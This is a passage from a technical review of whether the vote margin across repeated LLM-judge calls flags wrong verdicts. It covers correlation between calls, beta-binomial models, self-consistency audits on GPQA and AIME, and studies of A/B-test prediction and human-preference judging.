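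Putting the judge's average accuracy into Condorcet's formula would hide most of this risk. With p = 0.77 for every item, the formula gives a 99.8% chance that a 5–0 verdict is right, 97% for a 4–1 verdict and 77% for a 3–2 verdict. In the mixture, the chances are 86%, 75% and 60%.

The average accuracy of a single vote is also a poor guide to how often the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of items with an average accuracy of 70%, using 14 votes per item. If a single vote has a 70% chance of being right on every item, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the chance is 51% on half the items and 89% on the other half, the majority is right only 76% of the time.

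### What more votes change

With 101 calls per item in the mixture, the majority is almost always right on the items with p = 0.6 and wrong on all 15 items with p = 0.1. Accuracy rises from 80% to about 85% and levels off there. A rule that accepts only unanimous verdicts would accept almost nothing, because even an item with p = 0.95 has less than a 1% chance of 101 matching votes.

Narrow margins now also go with fewer errors. The 15 items with p = 0.6 have margins around 0.2, and only about 2% of their verdicts are wrong. The other 85 items have margins around 0.8 or 0.9, and 18% of their verdicts are wrong. If every item with a margin below 0.5 went to a human, the human would be reviewing the verdicts least likely to be wrong.

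That reversal is partly an artefact of the invented numbers, because the judge was slightly more likely to be right than wrong on every close item. If 8 of those items had p = 0.6 and 7 had p = 0.4, then with unlimited votes 47% of the narrow verdicts would be wrong. A real judge probably has close items with p above 0.5 and others with p below it, so narrow margins should remain risky however many votes are sampled.

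The 15 bad items are also slightly easier to find because their margins settle at 0.8, while those of the 70 good items settle at 0.9. With enough calls, a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two groups. If the bad items had p = 0.05 instead, both groups would have the same margins and no threshold could separate them. With unlimited votes, AUROC would be 0.82 in the first case and 0.41, which is worse than chance, in the second.

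Sampling more verdicts makes the margin more accurate, but not necessarily a better warning of error. The extra verdicts remove errors caused by chance, which a narrow margin in a small sample flags well, but leave the errors that the judge makes consistently.

A gain in accuracy from voting also doesn't show that the margin is informative. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) classifies how majority accuracy can change as votes are added, and shows that some differences between sets of items never affect it. Suppose a judge's chance of voting correctly is 0.95 on each of 80 items. On 20 harder items, the chance could be 0.9 for 10 and 0.1 for the other 10, or 0.6 for 10 and 0.4 for the other 10. Majority accuracy is the same in both cases for any odd number of votes: 86% with one and 90% with five. But with five votes, 58% of the errors are unanimous in the first case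 and 9% in the second.

### If the judge can also answer tie

With more than two possible verdicts, the right one can win without a probability above one half, as long as it is the most likely. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of majority voting approaches 1 if the right answer is the most likely and 0 if any wrong answer is more likely.

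Suppose a judge picks A with probability 0.40, B with 0.35 and tie with 0.25. As more votes are taken, A becomes more likely to win. That result is correct if A is the right verdict, even though most single calls are wrong, but it is an error if the right verdict is a tie. The vote counts are again the same in both cases. But a tie option makes narrow leads more common, because the leading verdict can have well under half the votes.

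### Independent calls, correlated results

Calls on the same item can be independent and still tend to be right or wrong together. If p for an item is known to be 0.6, the first call gives no further information about the second. But p is usually unknown, and a right answer on the first call suggests that the item is easy. In the mixture of 100 items, a call is right 77% of the time overall. The next call on the same item is right 89% of the time after a right call, but only 36% of the time after a wrong one.

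Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, gives the correlation between two calls on the same item as

ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the average of p over the items. It is 0 if every item has the same p, and 1 if the judge is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest. In the mixture it is 0.53.

A beta-binomial model turns this into a prediction for the whole vote count. It first draws p for each item from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and then makes N independent calls with that p. The two parameters of the curve follow from the average accuracy and the correlation:

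α = μ(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1)

The probability that j of the N calls are right is

C(N, j) × B(j + α, N − j + β) / B(α, β)

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j calls from N, and B is the beta function. When ρ is small, the curve has a single peak near μ. When ρ is large, it is U-shaped, with most items close to 0 or 1.

These are the model's predictions for five votes from a judge with an average accuracy of 80%:

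| Correlation ρ | Votes that are unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | Split verdicts that are wrong | Errors that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 9% | 36% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 18% | 48% | 84% |

As the correlation rises, split verdicts become rarer and more likely to be wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, almost half of them are wrong, but they account for only 16% of the errors.

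Yang and colleagues tested the model on judges that voted repeatedly, estimating the correlation from the votes and predicting how accurate each majority would be. On LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax judges. Predictions that assumed independent votes with one common p had a median error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the beta-binomial predictions. On PandaLM, which covers a broader range of instructions, the beta-binomial model reduced the median error from 9.3 points to 0.4.

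Yang and colleagues' smallest Qwen3 judge gained only about two percentage points from five votes. If p had equalled the judge's single-call accuracy of 46.3% on every item, five votes should have lowered accuracy to about 43%. The beta-binomial model, which lets p vary between items, predicts almost no change at a correlation of about 0.95. It also implies that about 95% of the five-vote counts would be unanimous and that more than half of those would be wrong. Yang and colleagues checked the model only against majority accuracy, so these last two figures are predictions.

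High correlations aren't peculiar to LLMBar. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, with ten calls per item at temperature 0.7. The judges decided whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Zhang and Martinez convert this into an effective number of votes:

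effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten calls provided as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent calls. As the number of calls grows, this equivalent number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between calls, so no number of calls on those items could provide more information than two independent calls.

The formula measures how much repeated calls help in estimating a judge's error rate across items. For a single item, ten calls still estimate how often the judge would pick A much more accurately than one call does, but they don't show whether A is right.

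The same ambiguity can affect a whole judge. Zhang and Martinez also fitted a beta-binomial model to the votes, without labels, to infer which answers were right. They had to assume that a judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The assumption failed in 7 of their 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, all on harder questions with the reference answer withheld. In those seven, the model ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not, with an average AUROC of 0.37 for picking out right answers. Labels for 10% of the items greatly improved the estimate of how many answers were right, but the ranking of individual answers was still worse than chance.

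Even with labels, average accuracy and correlation don't determine majority accuracy. Liu derives the highest and lowest majority accuracy compatible with any given pair of values. For the mixture's values of 0.77 and 0.53, majority accuracy must be between 75% and 83% with three votes. With unlimited votes, the range is 60% to 94%, because the two values don't determine how many items have p just above one half rather than just below it. The beta-binomial model produces a single prediction by assuming a particular distribution of p, but a judge with a different distribution could have the same accuracy and correlation.

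The correlation also depends on settings such as temperature. Liu asked Llama 3.1 8B whether pairs of questions were duplicates. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2 lowered both the accuracy of a single call and the correlation. Using five votes instead of one changed accuracy by −0.06 percentage points at the lower temperature and by +2.57 points at the higher one. Part of that gain was probably just the removal of noise that the higher temperature had added.

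Votes from different judge models aren't necessarily independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges' errors overlapped so much that nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

### When voting entrenches the error

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of items on both sides of one half. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items. In each, a judge reads either a long research report or the full record of a coding agent's work and decides whether it meets one criterion, such as the agent not revealing its hidden instructions. Human annotators supplied the reference labels.

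For the voting test, Peng and colleagues ran six judges nine times at temperature 1 on about a fifth of the items. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to criteria that the output meets and criteria that it fails, and averaged this over four categories. On research reports, voting never added more than 1.2 percentage points. On the coding records, these were the changes relative to one vote:

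| Votes | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +4.3 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 7 | +4.5 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| 9 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came by the fifth vote, but GPT-OSS-120B got worse with more votes. To find out why, Peng and colleagues estimated p for each coding criterion from that judge's nine runs. On the 80.2% of criteria where p was above one half, the majority of seven votes was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, the majority was right 10.5% of the time with one vote, 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and never with nine.

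The nine-vote result follows from how Peng and colleagues grouped the criteria. They put a criterion in the lower group if fewer than half of its nine votes were right, so the nine-vote majority was wrong for every criterion in that group. The lower group can also include criteria that the judge got wrong by chance rather than consistently. A criterion with a true p of 0.55 has about a 38% chance of landing there, although enough further votes would probably give the right verdict. A fairer test would group the criteria by one set of runs and measure accuracy on another.

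The split into two groups also doesn't fully explain the falling score. Between seven and nine votes, plain accuracy over both groups barely changes, from 80.4% to 80.2%, while the balanced score drops by 2.3 points. The agent failed only 145 of the 843 coding criteria in the full benchmark, so a few extra judging errors on those can lower the balanced score a lot.

The votes behind the lower group's figures can be worked out if each figure averages over every possible choice of votes from the nine runs. On that assumption, the figures fit a majority vote that was wrong on 35 of 177 criteria. All nine votes were wrong on 21 of the 35. Bad luck can't plausibly explain those 21, since a judge more likely to be right than wrong on a criterion would get all nine votes wrong less than 0.2% of the time. Five criteria had a 5–4 vote, and the majority was wrong on three of them. For this judge, then,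 the narrowest margins were about as unreliable as a coin toss, but they included only 3 of its 35 errors.

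## What do results on self-consistency decoding lead one to expect?

Researchers counted repeated answers to exam questions before they counted repeated verdicts, and much of the evidence about agreement still comes from such questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency decoding in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), sampled many replies and returned the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. One of their problems asks how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip if he stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The answer is 25 miles. Google's PaLM model answered 40 when it always took the most probable next token, but two of its sampled replies reached 25 through different reasoning.

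Self-consistency decoding assumes that correct reasoning can take many forms but should end at the same answer, while faulty reasoning should end at different ones. Voting over 40 samples per problem raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang, Wei and colleagues also found that accuracy there rose with the share of samples that agreed with the final answer, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign of low model confidence. These results come from models that are long out of date.

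By 2024 researchers were treating agreement itself as a confidence score. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) credits the vote margin to work by Lyu and colleagues that year. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each vote by the model's confidence in that reply and needed far fewer samples than a plain count to find the right answer. However, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven weighting methods with a plain majority vote, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better, mainly because weighting almost never changed the winning answer.

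### Ding's audit

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement on much harder questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course sampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. AIME is a US mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant took 25 questions from each benchmark and ran them under two conditions, either two model sizes or one model with and without chain-of-thought prompting. They drew 50 samples per question in each condition at temperature 1, which produced 5,300 vote counts from 265,000 samples.

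The table shows how agreement related to correctness. The middle columns are for GPQA, and the ranges for GPT-4.1 mini cover three groups of participants. The rank correlation measures how consistently higher vote shares go with correct majority answers, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Model | Average vote share | Majority right | Counts with a share of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
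|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80–0.83 | 51–52% | 59–67% | 36–43% | 0.26–0.35 | 0.52–0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The correlation was positive in every case but never above 0.59. GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. Its majority answer had a vote share of at least 0.8 in 77% of its GPQA counts, and accepting only those answers would have cut the error rate from 52% to 48%. For mini with chain-of-thought, the same threshold would have cut the error rate from 42% to 28%.

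Low agreement still signaled a higher risk of error. The figures for GPT-4.1 imply that about two thirds of majority answers with a vote share below 0.8 were wrong. But these answers made up less than a third of the model's errors, because its votes were rarely that divided.

Rank correlations understate how well agreement orders the answers. Correctness takes only two values, so even a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have a correlation of only about 0.87 when half the answers are right and few scores tie. When 17% are right, as for GPT-4.1 on AIME, the maximum is about 0.65. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, calculated AUROC from Ding's data and got 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME. GPT-4.1 had the lowest value on both benchmarks.

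Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy more than it improved agreement as a predictor of correctness. It raised the accuracy of mini's majority answer by 6.6 percentage points on GPQA and 8.0 on AIME. The correlation between agreement and correctness rose by 0.12 on GPQA, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.27, and by only 0.03 on AIME.

Ding also compared agreement with two other signals on 50 GPQA questions, using mini. One was stated confidence, the average of ten ratings from 0 to 100 that the model gave its own answers. The other was P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its most common answer is correct. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19. With so few questions, the intervals overlap heavily. Stated confidence could be read for only 39 of the 50 questions, so its figure describes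 a different and probably easier set. A combination of the signals correlated with correctness about as well as agreement alone but had a much lower calibration error, 0.13 rather than 0.30.

The audit has several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the model versions. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong reference answers, which would make agreement look worse than it is. Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 GPQA questions, using fixed, dated versions of the models. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more, with an average share of 0.89 against 0.82, although both models got 48% right. A small check on newer Claude models gave similar results. Opus 4.7 had a share of at least 0.8 on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and only 20%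 of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and isn't a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) report better results for three open-weight reasoning models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Agreement across eight samples had an AUROC of 0.90 on AIME and 0.75 on GPQA. Contrary to Ding's small comparison, stated confidence did slightly better on average than agreement in all three of their subject areas.

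### Why wrong answers agree

Zhang and colleagues tested how much agreement on a wrong answer would appear if the samples were independent. For each run (one set of 50 samples for a question) in which the most common answer was wrong, they used other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model picks the right answer and each of the wrong ones. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities, kept the simulated runs in which a wrong answer won, and compared the winning answer's average vote share in those runs with its average in the real ones.

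For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulated agreement was 81–93% of the real agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Simulations that spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong options gave only 34–55%. So the model's preference for a particular wrong option on a particular question can explain most of the agreement on GPQA.

The gap on AIME may come from the way the data were collected. Participants used different prompts, and a question's most attractive wrong answer could change with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary between runs, the simulations produced more agreement than the real data. When they sampled five open-weight models themselves, with a fixed set-up and four runs of 32 votes per question, the simulations reproduced essentially all the agreement on both benchmarks. The models and the set-up changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which change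 closed the gap.

The open-weight test uses one model and one prompt, which is closer to how people sample a judge. Its result fits the earlier statistical model, in which calls are independent and accuracy varies from item to item.

The prompt can affect which wrong answer gets the most votes. Zhang and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 mini runs by different participants on the same question. The most common answer differed in 40% of the GPQA pairs. Even when the first run had a vote share of at least 0.98, the other run had a different most common answer 17% of the time. Near-unanimous agreement among 50 votes under one prompt is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem.

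### How many wrong answers are there to agree on?

If a model answers a question correctly on 30% of calls, voting can produce either the right or the wrong answer, depending on how the errors are distributed. If the answer is a whole number and the other 70% of calls are spread evenly over 20 wrong numbers, each wrong number gets 3.5%, so with enough votes the right answer wins easily with a vote share of only 0.30. If there are just two options, all the wrong votes go to the same one, and it wins with a share of 0.70.

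*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) turns this into a rule. If the most popular wrong answer gets at most 1/L of the probability that goes to wrong answers, its overall share can't exceed 1/L, so any answer with a larger share must be right. For example, if the wrong answers are split evenly among three options, L is 3 and any answer with a share above one third must be right. With only one possible wrong answer, L is 1, so no share is high enough to guarantee that the leading answer is right.

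The guarantee applies to the model's true probabilities rather than a noisy count, and calculating L requires knowing the right answer. Khanbayov and Kurban measured L by giving three vision models labelled questions about charts. Among the questions where a wrong answer led, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50. The safe share at the median was therefore 0.67 to 0.75, and half of those questions needed a higher share.

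What matters is how many wrong answers attract votes, not how many are available. Althoubi measured this as the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question match. The test used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. The two figures in each cell are for the two models:

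| Benchmark | Possible answers | Wrong answers match, reasoning off | Wrong answers match, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1,000 | 0.14, 0.10 | 0.26, 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | open-ended | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.59 |
| MATH-500 | open-ended | 0.38, 0.30 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option exam questions) | 10 | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.75, 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.77, 0.74 |

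Two wrong answers to the same question matched about as often on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, as on GPQA, which has four. If the models had picked evenly among the wrong options, the probability of a match would have been 0.11 on MMLU-Pro and 0.33 on GPQA. On both benchmarks, the wrong votes were about as concentrated as if the models had picked evenly among fewer than two wrong options per question. On AIME, the equivalent number was between 4 and 10.

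Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons. It also made agreement a slightly worse guide to correctness. On MATH-500, the two models had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.94 with reasoning on, and 0.95 and 0.96 with it off. Across the other four benchmarks, reasoning lowered AUROC by about 0.06. These results don't justify turning reasoning off, because the models were more accurate with it on. But a judge that reasons may give a wrong verdict more consistently than one that doesn't.

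If scattered errors make agreement informative, high agreement should be better evidence on AIME than on GPQA. Ding's data support this. The table compares the accuracy of majority answers over all runs with their accuracy in the fifth of runs with the highest agreement:

| Model | AIME, all runs | AIME, highest agreement | GPQA, all runs | GPQA, highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23% | 59% | 40% | 55% |
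| GPT-4.1 mini | 31% | 74% | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 44% | 83% | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 42% | 48% | 59% |

High agreement multiplied the odds of being right by roughly 4 to 6 on AIME and by 1.6 to 3.5 on GPQA. Part of the difference is due to ties. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer all 50 times in half its GPQA runs, so its "highest fifth" contains half the data. But 41% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

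The benchmarks differ in more than the number of possible answers, since AIME is mathematics and these models found it harder. Easier maths problems show a similar contrast with yes-or-no questions. In tests by Huang and colleagues, voting over 20 samples removed between 13% and 40% of four models' errors on GSM8K, where the answer is a number, and between 3% and 16% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend on general knowledge. Every model gained less on StrategyQA. The number of possible answers may not fully explain the difference, since voting can fix a slip in arithmetic more easily than a missing fact.

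Del and colleagues found that agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of only 0.71 on GSM8K, where answers are open-ended, which was lower than on four-option GPQA. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, it ranged from 0.67 for law and history to 0.84 for engineering. These results suggest that the number of possible answers doesn't alone determine how well agreement predicts correctness. One possible explanation for GSM8K is that strong models rarely make random slips on easy problems, so the few errors left are ones they make repeatedly, even though many different wrong answers are possible.

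### From answers to verdicts

Ding introduces the audit as a warning about LLM judges, but it tests models that answer questions. When those models make different mistakes, the wrong answers split the vote. Turning answers into verdicts can remove this protection, because different mistakes can lead to the same wrong verdict.

Suppose a model tries Henry's bike problem ten times. Three attempts reach the correct answer of 25 miles, and the other seven each reach a different wrong distance. A vote over the answers picks 25, which has three votes while every other answer has one. Now suppose the model is judging whether "25 miles" is correct by solving the problem and comparing answers. The same ten attempts give three votes for yes and seven for no, so the judge rejects a correct answer by a margin of 0.4.

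If the proposed answer is "40 miles" and only one of the seven wrong attempts reached 40, the vote is nine to one for no, the correct verdict. A judge that works this way will accept a wrong answer only if most of its attempts make the same mistake, but it can reject a correct answer by making many different mistakes. A wide margin for yes should therefore be better evidence than an equally wide margin for no. This holds only if the judge solves the problem independently, because a judge that reads the proposed answer first may follow its reasoning and repeat its mistake.

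A pairwise judge has even less protection against wrong votes agreeing. If answer A gives 25 miles and answer B gives 40, a judging attempt that calculates 45 supports neither. The judge still has to choose, and may fall back on, say, the length or tone of the answers. If it does so the same way each time, all of those votes go to the same answer. A tie option lets wrong votes split between two verdicts, but it helps much only if they split fairly evenly.

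Having only two options also limits how well any margin can rank errors. Althoubi calculates a ceiling for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest evenly. A lucky guess produces the same kind of vote as an unlucky one, so no count can tell them apart. If c is the chance of guessing right and a is the overall accuracy, the model knows a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

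K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

With two equally likely verdicts, c is 0.5 and the ceiling simplifies to 1.5 − 0.5/a. A judge that is right 70% of the time can't exceed 0.79, and one that is right 80% of the time can't exceed 0.875. With four options, the ceilings for the same accuracies are 0.93 and 0.96. With thousands of possible answers, the ceiling is close to 1 because guesses are almost never right. These ceilings assume the judge errs only when it guesses wrong. A judge that also consistently prefers the wrong answer on some items will do worse.

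Position bias, which judges also show, can inflate agreement on multiple-choice questions. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and sampled 50 answers under each of three orders. The most common answer kept the same content across all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1, so part of the agreement among samples was on an option's letter rather than its content.

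GPQA is thus a closer guide to judging than AIME, but it may still overstate how well a judge's margin predicts error, since it has three wrong options rather than one. On GPQA, agreement had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68 for the GPT-4.1 models and an average of 0.75 for three reasoning models. A judge's margin could do better on an easier task, where more of the errors come from close calls, but it is unlikely to match the 0.90 on AIME. Comparing margins between judges could also be misleading. In the audit, GPT-4.1 had wider margins than mini but was no more accurate, so a judge with mostly unanimous votes may just be more repetitive.

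## How well has the margin flagged wrong verdicts by judges?

Testing the margin directly requires calling one judge many times on each item, comparing each majority verdict with a reference label, and showing how the error rate changes with the margin. Many studies do the first two but publish only averages. The direct evidence comes mainly from three studies, none a clean test. Dooskin (*The Judge Knows When It Knows*, 2026) asked a judge which version of a web page had won a live experiment. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (*SCOPE*, 2026) compared five-vote counts with human preferences. Lail and Markham used the spread of repeated scores instead of votes.

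| Study | Judge | Calls | Temperature | Reference label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dooskin | Gemini 3 Flash | 16–20 per item | not stated | winner of a live experiment | kappa of 0.14 overall, 0.29 at a margin of 0.6 or more |
| Badshah and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | 5 per item | 0.7 | human preference | AUROC at or below chance in five of six tests |
| Lail and Markham | a smaller, cheaper judge | 8 per answer | 1.0 | the one correct answer of four | AUROC of 0.60 |

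Peng and colleagues' nine-vote test, described earlier, adds a partial fourth result: 21 of GPT-OSS-120B's 35 errors were unanimous.

### Predicting A/B tests

An A/B test shows two versions of a page to different visitors and measures which does better, for example at getting people to buy something. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells a tool that tries to pick the winner in advance, so it has a stake in the result. For each of 330 past tests, Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both versions and voted 16 to 20 times on which had won.

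Dooskin showed the screenshots in both orders, after an early check found that the judge leaned towards whichever came second, regardless of content. As in Yagubyan's study, the votes can therefore split because of order as well as random sampling. Some of the errors the margin flags here may come from position bias, which repeating an identical call would miss.

The tests came from the case library of an agency that helps websites increase sales. The new version, B, won 76% of the tests with a recorded winner, so a judge that always answered B would look fairly accurate without knowing anything. Dooskin therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which is zero for such a judge. These are the results at four thresholds, with 95% intervals in brackets:

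| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, significant results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.141 (0.034 to 0.245) | 0.108 (−0.049 to 0.264) |
| Margin of at least 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 (0.112 to 0.470) | 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555) |
| Margin of at least 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 (0.080 to 0.504) | 0.267 (−0.045 to 0.556) |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.268 (0.011 to 0.515) | 0.165 (−0.151 to 0.492) |

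The last column leaves out tests in which the difference between the pages could easily have been due to chance. Dooskin recalculated the statistics and found that 44% of the recorded winners came from such tests.

Accepting only the half of the verdicts with the widest margins roughly doubled kappa. If B won about equally often in both halves, the overall kappa is roughly the average of the two halves' kappas, so the rejected half's must have been close to zero. Verdicts with a margin below 0.6 (fewer than 16 votes out of 20 for the leader) therefore seem to have been little better than chance. This is the best evidence so far that a narrow margin predicts error.

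This isn't strong evidence, though, because the intervals overlap so much that the improvement itself is uncertain. Dooskin tried four thresholds and highlights the only one whose interval excludes zero on the significant tests. This makes a chance result more likely, so Dooskin labels the finding exploratory. Stricter thresholds didn't help. Kappa was slightly lower for unanimous verdicts than for those with a margin of at least 0.6, although this difference is also well within the noise.

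Most of the gain remained when Dooskin applied a threshold to random subsets of the recorded votes. Accepting only 3–0 verdicts gave a kappa of 0.215 at 56% coverage, and accepting only 5–0 verdicts gave 0.253 at 42%. Nine votes with a margin of at least 0.6 gave 0.264 at 46%. Votes on the same test had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.51, depending on the judge and prompt, so all 16 votes together provided about as much information as two or three independent ones.

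### The held-out test

Dooskin fixed the rules in advance for a second test, on 109 A/B tests that played no part in calibrating the unanimity rule. They weren't entirely fresh, because an earlier run with different settings had already scored about 103 of them. This time only unanimous verdicts counted. The judge was unanimous on 33 tests and right on 25 of them, or 75.8%, yet kappa was −0.100. The breakdown shows why:

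| | B won | A won |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose B | 25 | 2 |
| Judge chose A | 6 | 0 |

B won 31 of these 33 tests, so always answering B would have been right 93.9% of the time. The judge chose B in 82% of its verdicts. If its verdicts were unrelated to the actual winners, they would still match in about 78% of cases (0.82 × 0.94 + 0.18 × 0.06). The judge was right in 75.8%, slightly less than chance, so kappa is slightly negative. It was wrong every time it chose A.

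Dooskin calls the result inconclusive because the test was too small. Detecting a true kappa of 0.30 with 80% probability would have taken about 140 unanimous verdicts. Under the rules fixed in advance, the test therefore couldn't have confirmed the earlier finding.

Kappa depends almost entirely on the two tests that A won. If the judge had got one of them right, kappa would have been 0.14, and if it had got both right, 0.34, as good as the earlier results. The 95% interval, from −0.200 to 0.000, doesn't rule out real skill, because its upper limit is an artefact of Dooskin's method, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed verdicts. None of those verdicts is a correct A, so no new sample can contain one, and without one kappa can't rise above zero.

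The test also can't show whether unanimous verdicts were better than the others, because Dooskin reports kappa only for the 33 that passed.

Unanimity did predict that the judge would give the same verdict again, even when that verdict was wrong. An earlier run, which used a different number of votes and a slightly different prompt, had covered 31 of the same 33 tests, and the judge gave the same answer on all 31. Across all the tests that both runs covered, the answers matched 81.6% of the time.

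One of the repeated errors concerned a sign-up page. All 36 votes over two runs favoured an interactive version that drew visitors in gradually, but the plain form won by a statistically significant difference. Dooskin attributes such errors to popular beliefs about web design that the model picked up in training, and reports that they cluster by type of design change. However, six errors spread over four types are weak evidence of clustering.

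A similar explanation applies to a comparison with a second model. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same version on all 34 tests where each model's own verdicts were unanimous. The two models agreed with each other (kappa of 0.74) more than either agreed with the real winners (about 0.2). Accepting a verdict only when both models were unanimous raised kappa with the real winners to 0.39 at 21% coverage, but this result is for a panel of two models, not one judge's margin.

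The task may be nearly impossible. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests judged 50 of these pairs, half won by A and half by B, and were right 48.5% of the time. They were no more accurate when they felt confident. If a screenshot contains little information about which page will win, no measure of confidence can reliably separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The margin could do much better on tasks where a judge can find the error by reading the answers, such as checking facts.

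### Five votes against human preferences

Badshah and colleagues ran a more typical judging task. They took 2,000 pairs of answers, excluding ties, from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, judged each pair five times at a temperature of 0.7, with the vote share as the confidence score.

The vote share flagged wrong verdicts no better than chance. Its AUROC for the smaller judge was 0.413 on MT-Bench and 0.446 on Chatbot Arena, and for the larger judge it was 0.464 on MT-Bench and 0.501 on RewardBench. Taken at face value, the values below 0.5 mean that wrong verdicts tended to have slightly wider margins than right ones.

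Another result from the same test makes these figures hard to interpret. The majority of the smaller judge's five votes was right on 84.3% of MT-Bench pairs, whereas a single call at temperature 0 was right on 73.1%. In other studies, voting has added a few points at most. Sampling can't explain the jump for a judge that gives only a verdict, because with enough votes the majority is the judge's most probable verdict, which is what a call at temperature 0 returns. Combining both answer orders doesn't explain it either, since that raised accuracy only to 73.8%. The five-vote runs probably differed in some other way, perhaps by letting the judge reason first, but Badshah and colleagues don't explain the gain.

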